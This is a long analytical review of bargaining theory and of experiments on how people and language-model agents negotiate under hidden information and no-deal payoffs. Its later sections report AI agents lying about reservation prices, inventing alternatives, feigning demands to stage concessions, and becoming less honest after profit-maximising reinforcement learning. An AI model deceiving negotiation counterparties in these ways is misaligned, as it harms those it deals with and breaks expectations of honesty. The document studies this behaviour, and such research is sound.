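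Another possibility is to make failure costly without preventing the trade. In *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (2016), a trusted third party collects both reservation prices and lets the talks begin only if a deal is possible. If the talks then fail, the trade goes ahead anyway. The buyer pays her reservation price, the seller receives his, and the community keeps the difference. If the buyer's reservation price were 80 cents and the seller's 30, the community would get 50 cents and the parties would gain nothing.

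This design doesn't charge pairs that have nothing to trade, and it loses no gains from trade. But it depends on the prices the parties report, so they now have an incentive to lie in the report instead of in the negotiation. A buyer who reports 60 cents instead of 80 pays 20 cents less if the talks fail, and risks losing the trade only if the seller's price is above 60.

### Deals that should not happen

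A large enough penalty leads people to trade when they should not. Suppose each side pays 50 cents for failing to agree. It is then an equilibrium for every buyer and every seller to name 50 cents, whatever the good is worth to them. A buyer who thinks it worthless loses 50 cents by trading, but she would lose just as much by refusing. Every pair agrees, but in half of the pairs the good goes to the person who values it less, and these losses cancel out the gains in the other half.

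The same can happen in training if the reward does not treat a bad deal as worse than no deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two openly downloadable models in two stages. Imitating example negotiations made the models hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning then raised the deal rate again but gave up some of the surplus. The researchers attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from the acceptance of a losing deal. They recommend an explicit penalty for losing deals, which would lower the payoff for a bad agreement without lowering the payoff for no deal.

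### What no bargaining procedure can achieve

A designer might hope to avoid impasses with better rules, such as more rounds of offers or a neutral mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this is impossible under fairly general conditions:

- The buyer's and seller's values are private and independent, and each could lie anywhere within a known range.
- The two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile.
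- Both parties are risk neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain.
- Each can refuse to take part after learning its own value.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade whenever, and only when, the buyer values the good more than the seller does. In the uniform example, no procedure produces higher total gains than the sealed-price game without a penalty, where the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

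The result covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game in equilibrium, however complicated, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then make the moves that each would have made. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different value, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which parties report their values honestly.

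Ausubel and colleagues show why getting both sides to report honestly and make every worthwhile trade requires outside money. Neither side can gain by lying if the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's. If the seller values the good at 40 cents and the buyer values it at 60, each gains the full 20 cents. But the buyer pays 40 cents and the seller receives 60, so someone else has to supply the other 20. In the uniform example, the average shortfall is 1/6. Any other procedure that produces every worthwhile trade gives the parties the same expected gains, apart from a fixed charge. The charge cannot cover the shortfall, because a buyer who thinks the good is worthless expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay it.

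The penalty of 1/6 produces every worthwhile trade only because the parties cannot refuse to take part. A buyer who thinks the good worthless is certain to lose 1/6, so she would join only if someone paid her 1/6 in advance, as would a seller who values the good at $1. Since nobody can identify these people in advance, every buyer and seller would need the payment, at a cost of 1/3 per pair. The penalties recover 1/6 per pair on average, which leaves a subsidy of 1/6. This is the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate for the uniform example, and it equals the parties' average total gain from trading. An AI agent may be unable to refuse a negotiation, but its principal can usually choose another platform.

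The theorem applies to parties that pursue their own interests. Two AI agents that always bid and ask their true values in the sealed-price game would make every worthwhile trade. But each principal would have a reason to replace its honest agent with one that misstates its value. Against an honest seller, a buyer who values the good at 60 cents gains 9 cents on average by bidding 60 and 12 cents by bidding 40.

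### How much is lost, and when the theorem does not apply

Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* that the best possible procedure always achieves at least half of the full gains from trade, even with many goods, buyers and sellers. For some distributions of values, it cannot guarantee more than half, even with a single good.

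Very simple rules can come close to the best. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the full gains from trade if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the uniform example, if the price is fixed at 50 cents and each side can only accept or refuse, a quarter of all pairs trade. They obtain 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% in the sealed-price game. Neither party can change the price, so neither has any reason to misstate its value. A designer who worries more about deception than about lost deals may prefer this rule.

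The theorem does not apply if both sides know that a deal is worthwhile. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a bag of rice was worth between $1.20 and $2.10 to the seller and between $2.10 and $3.00 to the buyer. A price of $2.10 is acceptable to both in every case, so the theorem cannot explain any failure to agree in those experiments. The theorem also requires that values can fall anywhere within a range. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, with equal probability. A fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade.

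Competition also reduces the loss that results when traders misstate their values. In a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers and a single price that balances supply and demand, traders misstate their values less as the market grows, and the loss shrinks even faster. Ausubel and colleagues survey results showing that the loss falls to roughly a hundredth when there are ten times as many traders.

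Changing what each side owns if the talks fail can also prevent the loss. Suppose two partners own a business, their values for it are independent and uniform, and one may buy the other out. If one partner owns all of it, the theorem applies. But if neither owns more than 78.9%, there is a procedure that always gives the business to the partner who values it more. A sole owner can only sell, so they want to exaggerate the value. A half owner might end up buying or selling, so overstating the value could help or hurt, and the no-deal outcome removes the reason to lie without punishing anyone.

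### Deadlines and the cost of delay

The sealed-price game ends after one offer from each side. This limit is hard to enforce because in 7/32 of cases (21.9%) the offers reveal a worthwhile deal that the rules forbid, and real negotiators would probably try again. The theorem still applies when further rounds are allowed. Ausubel and colleagues show that if both sides discount the future at the same rate, a delay has the same effect as a lower chance of a deal. If a deal loses 10% of its value each round, a certain deal after seven rounds is worth about as much as a 48% chance of the same deal now. A platform that removes its limit on rounds may therefore report a higher agreement rate while the parties lose as much as before.

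A penalty for delay works like a no-deal payoff that gets worse with every round. Suppose a designer allows ten rounds and wants each agent to lose 10 points if they never agree. The designer can deduct all 10 points at the end, or 1 point after each round without a deal. Deducting points each round encourages early agreement, because an agent that agrees in round 6 has already lost 5 points. With a single deduction at the end, that agent would lose nothing. The single deduction puts the most pressure on the last offer, because an agent that refuses it loses all 10 points. With deductions each round, refusing the last offer loses the agent only 1 more point, because the other 9 are already gone.

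Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Private Information*, found a similar deadline effect in a model where the parties have little power to commit. Some trades happen gradually before the deadline, and many happen right at it. Worse no-deal payoffs increase total trade, but also the share of agreements reached at the last moment. This could be a problem for AI agents, because an agent that miscounts its remaining turns may miss a deal it intended to accept.

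## Checking the predictions against experiments with people

A negotiator with a low no-deal payoff has more to hide but also loses more if the talks fail, and theory does not settle which effect is stronger. Theory does predict that a negotiator with a higher no-deal payoff gets a larger share of any deal, and that agreement becomes less common as that payoff rises. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions on people, mostly students.

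### Whether a poor alternative leads to more lies

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked participants to act as managers negotiating with potential clients. They told some that they had relatively few other potential clients and others that they had plenty. The managers with few were more likely to misrepresent information, according to *Ethics in Negotiation*, a Harvard Program on Negotiation guide adapted from an article that Tenbrunsel co-wrote. This fits the calculation for a desperate agent, which can gain a lot by passing for an ordinary one. The guide gives no rates or number of participants, so it shows only the direction of the effect.

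Aquino (1998), in *The Effects of Ethical Climate and the Availability of Alternatives*, found that having an alternative made no difference to how much 80 MBA students deceived in a role-play between a car maker and a parts supplier. When ethical standards were salient, the students deceived less and reached more equal agreements.

A study of 80 people can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 24 of 40 people without an alternative lied, and only 16 of 40 with one did. On a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the researchers would report no effect by the usual 5% standard. The two opposing effects may also have roughly cancelled out. But the same 80 students were enough to reveal the effect of ethical standards, which suggests that any effect of the alternative was smaller.

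Other evidence suggests the opposite of Tenbrunsel and Messick's result. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) cites data from Crott, Kayser and Lamm (1980) in which powerful negotiators bluffed more than weaker ones. Both results are consistent with theory, because managers with few clients have a poor alternative of their own to conceal, and a negotiator whose counterpart badly needs the deal can bluff with less risk.

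Results also depend on what a study counts as a lie. A manager who claims to have plenty of other clients is lying only if the claim is false. If most lies are invented alternatives, people with poor alternatives will tell more of them even if they are no less honest by character.

People also lie more when a lie can earn more. In another of Tenbrunsel's experiments, participants played partners dissolving a firm and gave supposedly honest estimates of their products' market share, which helped determine how they divided the firm's equity. Of those who stood to receive $1 for getting the most equity, 41% misrepresented their estimates, compared with 69% of those who stood to receive $100. The larger prize increased the gain from a successful lie, but the guide mentions no change in the penalty for failing to agree. A worse no-deal payoff usually changes both, so we can't predict from this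 result that harsher penalties for failure will increase lying.

### Lies about hidden sums and hidden alternatives

Boles and colleagues tested whether people lie more when the other side lacks information. They had 110 pairs of business students play four rounds of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money and a responder can only accept or refuse. The sums were $27, $47, $25 and $13. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got an outside option of $2, $3, $5 or $1. The responder could send a message before the offer, and the proposer could send one with it.

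In some pairs, both sides knew all the figures. In others, the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, or the proposer knew only that the outside option was between $1 and $8, or both were true. The researchers revealed some of the hidden figures after every second round and never revealed the rest.

The researchers scored each message 0 if it contained no deception, 1 if it was misleading and 2 if it was an outright lie. Secrecy greatly increased deception on both sides. Responders averaged 0.06 when the proposer knew the responder's outside option and about 0.25 when the proposer did not. Proposers averaged 0.07 when the responder knew the sum, 0.33 when the responder learned it only afterwards and 0.43 when the responder never learned it.

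Proposers and responders each deceived in about 14% of their opportunities, but 48 of the proposers' 60 deceptions were outright lies, compared with 23 of the responders' 61. The 14% includes rounds in which the other side already knew the truth. Of the 74 proposers whose sum was hidden, 25 (34%) deceived at least once in the first two rounds.

Responders gained from keeping their outside options secret, even without lying. Proposers who knew the outside option offered 41.2% of the sum on average, while those who never learned it offered 46.6%. The difference was sizeable given that the options were worth only a few dollars.

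The experiment does not show whether a worse outside option leads to more lies, because the outside option changed only from round to round, and the sum and the players' experience changed with it.

### What lies gained and what exposure cost

People respond to cheap talk, even though they often have good reason to ignore it. *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments* (Croson, Boles and Murnighan, 2003) found that lies about private information changed both offers and responses in ultimatum games, as did threats that the speaker would have had no reason to carry out. The effects were both short-term and long-term.

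Lying may still not benefit the negotiator. Boles and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Roth and Murnighan (1983) and Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in which inexperienced negotiators who tried to deceive had more disagreements instead of better deals. The theoretical threshold for lying depends on this added risk of impasse.

Exposure made refusals more likely still. In the third round of Boles and colleagues' experiment, responders accepted only 36% of offers from the 11 proposers whose earlier deception had been revealed, compared with 79% from the 14 whose deception had stayed hidden. This happened even though the exposed proposers offered more on average, 50% of the sum against 45%. The groups are small, and the evidence that exposure hurt liars more than honest proposers fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

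A rough calculation shows how such a response could deter lying. A proposer who offers half of $25 loses about $5.40 on average if the chance of acceptance falls from 79% to 36%. In the $47 round, proposers offered about $3 less when the responder did not know the sum. If a lie gained only that $3, and was certain to be exposed before another deal, the proposer would lose more than the lie gained.

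The participants could not have made this calculation in advance. They expected only two rounds, and the researchers revealed the hidden figures after the second, so as far as they knew there was no later deal to lose. The experiment shows how people react to an exposed lie, but it provides little evidence about whether the prospect of exposure would have kept the participants honest.

### How strongly no-deal payoffs affect the split

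Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested the Nash formula's prediction that each point added to a no-deal payoff moves the split by half a point. They drew no-deal payoffs at random and told both sides the amounts. People responded about half as much as predicted.

One explanation might be that people do not feel entitled to an advantage they got by luck. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, therefore made 176 participants earn their no-deal payoffs. Each participant spent five minutes turning letters into numbers with a key, and each finished "word" added 15 pence to that participant's no-deal payoff. Pairs then divided £10. Under one set of rules, the two sides each made one demand at the same time, and they got only their no-deal payoffs if the demands added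 up to more than £10. Under the other, they had two minutes to exchange proposals but could not send messages.

The table shows how strongly demands responded to the two no-deal payoffs, as a percentage of the predicted response.

| Rules | Neither no-deal payoff above half the sum | One no-deal payoff above half the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 27% | 70% |
| Two minutes of proposals | 67% | 82% |

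Only the 82% figure is statistically compatible with a full response. Anbarci and Feltovich attribute much of the pattern to the appeal of an equal split. When pairs could exchange proposals and neither no-deal payoff was above half the sum being divided, 42% of deals were equal splits. When one payoff was above half, the person with that payoff would have earned less from an equal split than from no deal, and only 8% of deals were equal splits.

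This partly resembles the outside option principle, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment supported. But Anbarci and Feltovich's participants also responded to no-deal payoffs below half the sum, which makes sense because both sides had to take those payoffs if they failed to agree.

Other studies that Anbarci and Feltovich review also found a weaker response than theory predicts. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied an outside option along with four other features of the bargaining, and responses ranged from 48% to 88% of the predicted size, depending on the outcome measured. Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) studied face-to-face bargaining, where many pairs split the money equally even when one person could have got around 80% of it without a deal. Seeing each other and having to sign a joint record of the agreement may have made it awkward for participants to insist on more.

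If people respond to a believed claim only half as strongly as predicted, a 10-point exaggeration in the 100-point example gains 2.5 points instead of 5. Lying is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.8% (2.5/52.5) to the risk of impasse, instead of 9.1%. This calculation assumes that people respond to a believed claim as they do to a known payoff, which these experiments did not test.

### Whether better no-deal payoffs make agreement rarer

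Boles and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on agreement rates, although they did not design it for this purpose. Every pair had a possible deal that both sides would have preferred to no deal, so every refusal was an impasse.

| Round | Sum | Responder's outside option | Option as a share of the sum | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27 | $2 | 7% | 87% |
| 2 | $47 | $3 | 6% | 95% |
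| 3 | $25 | $5 | 20% | 77% |
| 4 | $13 | $1 | 8% | 89% |

Responders accepted the fewest offers in round 3, when refusing cost them least relative to the sum, and the most in round 2, when refusing cost them most. Punishment of exposed liars explains only part of the drop in round 3, because the acceptance rate would still be about 82% without those 11 pairs. The pattern fits the prediction, but every pair played the rounds in the same order, so the size of the sum or the players' experience could also explain it.

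The rules of bargaining can matter as much as the payoffs. In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment, 62% of pairs agreed when each side made one demand, and 80% agreed when they could exchange proposals. Every pair again had an agreement zone, and average no-deal payoffs were almost the same under both sets of rules.

### What may not carry over to AI agents

Lying can be unpleasant for people even when nobody finds out. Aquino and Becker (2005), in *Lying in Negotiations*, gave 192 MBA students incentives to lie in a business negotiation and found that those who felt more distress were more inclined to deny their lies. If people expect such distress, they have another reason not to lie and will accept less risk of impasse to do so. Training may also make an AI agent reluctant to lie, but there is no reason to expect that reluctance to be equally strong or to depend on the same circumstances.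 A reminder about ethics that worked on Aquino's students may have a larger or smaller effect in an agent's prompt.

Human honesty also depends on how personal the encounter feels. The Harvard guide describes an experiment by Tenbrunsel, Diekmann and Naquin in which 73% of participants lied to a group of opponents but only 36% lied to an individual. The researchers found that people see dealing with a group as less personal and feel more justified in behaving unethically towards it.

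Punishment may be even harder to reproduce with AI agents. Responders who learned they had been deceived gave up money to punish the liar, earning an average of $6.45 in the next round, compared with $11.05 for those who never found out. An AI agent that simply maximises its payoff would accept a profitable offer from a known liar, so the liar would have little to fear from exposure.

Laboratory experiments also lack much of what keeps human negotiators honest elsewhere. Boles and colleagues' participants were anonymous, so a lie could not damage their reputation with anyone else. The same is true of AI agents that others cannot recognise.

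Whether AI agents favor equal splits is also uncertain. Language models may have picked up this preference from human writing, but instructions or further training could weaken it. The percentages in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments are therefore poor estimates of how AI agents will respond to a no-deal payoff. The effect of secrecy is more likely to carry over to AI agents because it does not depend on feelings or customs. Any negotiator has little to gain by misstating a figure that the other side can see.

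## Checking the predictions against AI agents

The most direct test of the theory would run the same AI agents through the same negotiations, vary only the payoff for failing to agree, and count the lies and the deals. A limited search found no such study. Most experiments set that payoff at zero, and others give each agent a private alternative without isolating its effect. These experiments show how often AI agents mislead each other, how often they agree, and whether they turn down deals that are worse than no deal, but the effect of changing the payoff still has to be inferred.

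### When a lie costs points

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) came closest, because it varied how much an agent loses by lying. In its bargaining game, two copies of the same language model discuss how to divide 100 tokens. After three rounds, each states how much it values the tokens, and the software divides them in proportion to the stated values. Suppose the true values are 10 and 30. If both agents are honest, the first gets 25 tokens. If the first claims 90 and the second stays honest, the first gets 75.

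The researchers counted a stated value as manipulation if it exceeded the true value by more than 10%. The penalty for misstating a value was 0, 80 or 250 points, and at 250 a lie always lost the agent more than it gained. They also varied the instructions, from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission, and the gap between the two agents' true values. Across 5,400 negotiations with six models, the penalty affected the lie rate 2.2 times as strongly as the instructions did, and about seven times as strongly as the gap in values. Llama was the only model that hardly reacted to the penalty. These ratios depend partly on how widely the researchers varied each factor, but they suggest that most of the models adjusted their lying to the penalty.

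A cut in the no-deal payoff would probably deter lying much less than a direct penalty of the same size. In this game, the penalty applies to every lie, and there can be no impasse because the software always divides the tokens. A lower no-deal payoff hurts a liar only if the lie prevents a deal. If a lie raises the risk of impasse by 10 percentage points, cutting the no-deal payoff by 80 points makes lying 8 points worse on average, and the agent has to estimate that risk itself.

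The lack of an impasse may also explain why the lies were so big. For most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, 76% to 100% of the overstatements that counted as manipulation were larger than 200 points. For Claude, 6% were. In an ordinary negotiation, a bigger lie is more likely to lose the deal. If that risk is absent, an agent that lies at all may as well tell a big lie.

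An agent's honesty in one game is a weak predictor of its honesty in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how often they manipulated in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative as a salesperson. Honesty can differ widely even between two kinds of negotiation. In Zhu and colleagues' contests, OpenAI's o4-mini-high told about 6 lies per 100 messages when it negotiated several issues and about 47 when it negotiated only the price.

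### Agents that people walked away from

Researchers at Facebook built some of the first agents that negotiated in ordinary language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two parties divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each party knows only its own values for the items, which add up to 10 points, and both get 0 points if they fail to agree. No item is worthless to both, so some division always gives each of them points, and every failure to agree is an impasse that leaves both worse off than they could have been.

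The first agent learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. The researchers then made it tougher through reinforcement learning on its own score and through planning. When planning, the agent simulated how the conversation might continue after each of several possible messages and sent the one with the best expected score. The table shows how the agents did against people.

| Agent | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Agent's average score per deal | Agent's average score, counting failures as 0 |
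|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The toughest agent got much better deals than the imitation agent, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its overall score was slightly lower. This was partly because it had trained against a copy of the imitation agent, with which it reached a deal 94.4% of the time. People were less patient with an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand, and many took 0 points rather than give in.

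The people's real payoff for failing to agree may have differed from those 0 points. Lewis and colleagues paid 15 cents for each human conversation they collected, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. If they paid the people who faced the agents in the same way, those people lost a few cents at most by walking away, so they could punish a stubborn opponent cheaply.

The agents also learned to pretend to want items that were worth nothing to them, so that they could later "compromise" by giving them up. In one conversation, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four books it didn't value. It then offered to give up the books if it could keep the hats, and it got the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic or given the agents examples of deception to copy, since the people in the training data were generally honest. Lewis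 and colleagues call it deceit, but some of these cases are borderline, because demanding the books is not in itself a claim about their value.

Newer agents can bargain hard without so many people walking away. Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate the price of a property with GPT-5, and 92.1% of 89 sessions ended in a deal. In the sessions they analysed, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus on average. This is only roughly comparable with the 2017 result, because the students were doing a course exercise and each side had a private fallback option (BATNA).

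### Misleading claims about the price of groceries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Two copies of the same model, one as buyer and one as seller, had up to six rounds to agree on the price of a grocery item. Each round followed the rules of the sealed-price game, except that both agents also sent a message. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent its reservation price and that it could always trade on the open market at that price if the bargaining failed.

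The researchers compared four conditions: both agents knew both reservation prices, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each agent knew only its own price and the range of the other's. Each model played 80 negotiations in each condition. Deal rates were between 97.5% and 100%, and only 11 of the 1,600 negotiations ended without a deal.

GPT-5.2 judged the agents' honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the agent lied outright about its reservation price, 1 means it made a misleading claim that was technically true, and 2 means it kept silent about facts that would help the other side. When only one agent knew both prices, that agent's average score was close to 1 for every model.

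| Model | Informed seller's share of the surplus | Informed buyer's share of the surplus | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Theory predicts that the agent with more information will take most of the surplus, but in this experiment it always got less than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed agents opening with extreme prices and the informed agents conceding towards them. The judge rated the uninformed agents as slightly trusting, so they did not simply dismiss the informed agents' misleading claims, but the claims were not convincing enough to offset those opening prices.

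The misleading claims may still have helped the agents that made them. The experiment did not compare honest and misleading messages from agents with the same information, and an honest informed agent might have done even worse. The models' average profits also cannot show whether misleading claims helped, because each model bargained with a copy of itself. Any profit one copy gained by misleading the other was lost by the other copy, so the average was bound to be about half the surplus.

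Some individual lies seem to have worked. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread with a reservation price of $1.32. It told the buyer, "I can't go below $2.30", and they traded at $2.30. The buyer would have paid up to $2.64, so the seller gained 98 cents and the buyer 34. But over all 80 negotiations in that condition, the Opus 4.7 sellers got only 46% of the surplus.

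Theory would predict the low honesty scores at these no-deal payoffs. At most 2.5% of negotiations failed in any condition, so misleading claims cannot have raised the average risk of impasse by more than 2.5 percentage points. In the 100-point example with no-deal payoffs of 0, exaggerating by 10 points is worthwhile at any added risk below 9%, provided the other side believes the claim. Agents therefore had little to lose by misleading the other side. We might expect even a heavy penalty for failure to make little difference here, because failure is so unlikely.

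### What lies gain and what they can cost

When two different models negotiate, the one that lies more tends to get more. In the contests that Zhu and colleagues ran, a gap of one lie per message between the two sides (for example, if one agent lied once in every message and the other never lied) was associated with an extra 3.23 percentage points of the surplus for the agent that lied more. A more typical gap of one standard deviation was associated with an extra 1.9 points.

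These figures leave out any deals that lies destroyed, because a failed negotiation has no surplus to share. To see how much that could matter, suppose that constant lying really does raise an agent's share from 50% to 53.23%. It is then worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 53.23 > 50,

where p is the added risk of impasse. That requires p to be below 6.1%. Some models failed to agree more often than that, so lies may have cost more than they gained, although we cannot tell how many of the failures were due to lies.

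The lies may not have caused the gain. Models that lie more may also make tougher offers, and toughness alone could win them a larger share. Similarly, agents that a judge rated higher for reputation got less of the surplus, by 1.8 points per standard deviation, perhaps because agreeable agents conceded more.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compares how language models and people bargain, found that some models made up BATNAs, most often a model it calls GPT-o4-mini. It also found that active listening and probing questions accounted for 30% of human strategies but less than 5% of the models'. A poor alternative should encourage lies about BATNAs, but without a comparison between good and poor alternatives, we cannot say that poor ones caused these lies.

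A false claim can also trap the agent that makes it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation between a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, whose cost was 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued the good at 26.6. Neither knew the other's figure. The agents had six messages, and both would get nothing if they failed to agree.

The buyer opened at 23.3, and the seller replied that its cost was higher than that. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that this would give it a profit of 2.6, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer concluded in its own reasoning that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25, and it made a final offer of 26. With no messages left for a counteroffer, the seller could accept a profit of 3.6 or get nothing. It refused, again claiming that the price was below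 its cost.

This resembles the case in which a liar has to turn down a good offer because accepting it would expose the lie, except that exposure would not have harmed this seller, since the negotiation was over. The seller may have refused only to stay consistent with what it had already said, or because it had lost track of its real cost. Erdogan and colleagues do not claim that the false statement changed the outcome or that the seller meant to deceive. Still, this agent refused a profitable offer even though its payoff without a deal was zero.

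In another of their negotiations, GPT-5.1 claimed that no exchange of goods could benefit both sides. Its opponent, a Gemini model, prevented any damage by challenging the claim, and the two went on to make the exchange with the largest possible total gain.

### When agents fail to agree

Almost every negotiation in the grocery experiment ended in a deal, so there were too few failures for it to have shown the predicted rise in agreement when no-deal payoffs are worse. The experiments by Erdogan and colleagues produced more failures and tested what causes them, but they also gave every agent zero for failing to agree.

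Each of ten models bargained with a copy of itself over a single good, and there was always a price that would benefit both sides. In one condition, the agents knew only that such a price existed. In another, they knew each other's exact cost and value. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1 agreed in 70% of negotiations in the first condition and 93.3% in the second. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%. For these models at least, hidden reservation values cause impasses, which is consistent with the theory.

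The additional deals were very unequal. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal by the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an equal split scores 1. The average score for GPT-5.1's deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A single deal that scores 0.84 splits the gains about 70 to 30, and one that scores 0.24 splits them about 94 to 6.

The agent that moved first usually got the larger share of the surplus. When the negotiation allowed only one offer and one reply, and both sides knew the exact figures, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they replied. A seller that accepts 0.4% is comparing the offer only with its no-deal payoff. People in similar games often refuse such offers, and those who make the offers usually propose much more.

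This suggests that a no-deal payoff could affect some AI agents more than it affects people. If the replying seller had an alternative worth 20% of the surplus, the buyer would have to offer slightly more than that, instead of almost nothing. No experiment has tested this prediction. It would not hold for every model or setting, because several models came much closer to an equal split when they had six messages.

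Low no-deal payoffs may also encourage last-minute demands, because they make such demands harder to refuse. With six messages and full information, GPT-5.1 was still bargaining at its last chance to make an offer in 17 of 30 negotiations. In 13 of those 17, it demanded more than in its previous proposal, so its opponent had to accept worse terms or get nothing. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, 5 negotiations lasted that long, and the demand rose in 2 of them.

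When agents could not talk, more information instead reduced agreement. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. When the agents knew only who valued the good most and whose costs were lowest, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they knew everyone's exact figures, these shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. The sellers asked for more above their costs and the buyers bid further below their values, so many bids no longer met the asking prices. Because each agent submitted only one price, it could not back down from its demand as it could over several messages.

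A high agreement rate can also hide value lost to delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain negotiations, measures how often AI agents agree, how many rounds they take, and how much of the possible value remains after losses from delay. In its theoretical benchmark, rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile. Agents that always agreed but took longer would match the benchmark's agreement rate and still lose value. A harsher payoff for never agreeing would have little effect on such agents, but a penalty for each extra round might speed them up.

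### Whether agents turn down deals that are worse than no deal

All these predictions assume that an agent compares each offer with its no-deal payoff. The models in Zhu and colleagues' contests seldom accepted less than that payoff, but the researchers had screened them for this. They started with 326 models and ended with 13, after further checks and some later additions. Models chosen without such a test will probably accept less than their no-deal payoff more often.

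Claude Sonnet 5 made such mistakes in the single-good negotiations that Erdogan and colleagues ran. It tried to accept a loss-making price in 8 of 90 negotiations when it had no information about the other side's figures, and in 5 of 90 when its only information was that a profitable price existed. It never did so in the 90 negotiations where it had both figures. The software blocked all 13 deals and gave both sides zero.

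In 11 of the 13 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse. One buyer who valued the good at 41.4 accepted a price of 55, even after calculating that it would lose 13.6 and should reject the offer. This agent had the right no-deal payoff and calculated correctly, but it did not act accordingly. Changing the payoff in its prompt might therefore change its reasoning without changing what it does.

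Both kinds of error matter to anyone who sets a no-deal payoff. An agent that accepts bad deals makes the agreement rate misleadingly high, and one that refuses good offers, like the seller with the false cost claim, makes it misleadingly low. We can't infer from either error how an agent that reasons correctly would respond to a different payoff.

### Training agents to maximise profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also set the no-deal payoff at zero when they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to earn a larger share of the surplus. They used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. They trained a buyer against an untrained seller, a seller against an untrained buyer, and a single model that played both roles.

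The trained buyers pushed prices down by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty scores fell by about 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 4. Training with CISPO and GRPO produced almost the same prices and honesty, but the CISPO buyer's agreement rate was 6.3 percentage points higher. Agreement rates can therefore differ even when honesty is almost the same.

Sellers changed more. The table compares them with the untrained model when only the seller knew both reservation prices.

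| Training method | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty score | Change in deal rate (percentage points) | Change in seller's gain, as a share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +35% | −0.44 | −13 | +31% |
| CISPO | +47% | −0.72 | −28 | +18% |

The CISPO seller charged more and was less honest, but it gained less overall, probably because it lost twice as many deals. Its average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so buyers who made a deal would on average have done better on the open market, even though their prompt said they could always buy there.

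When one model played both roles, it closed fewer deals after training, and the two sides' combined gain usually fell. With CISPO, it fell from 90.0% to 83.1% of the possible surplus in negotiations where only the buyer knew both prices. The seller's honesty also fell, by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO when neither side knew the other's price.

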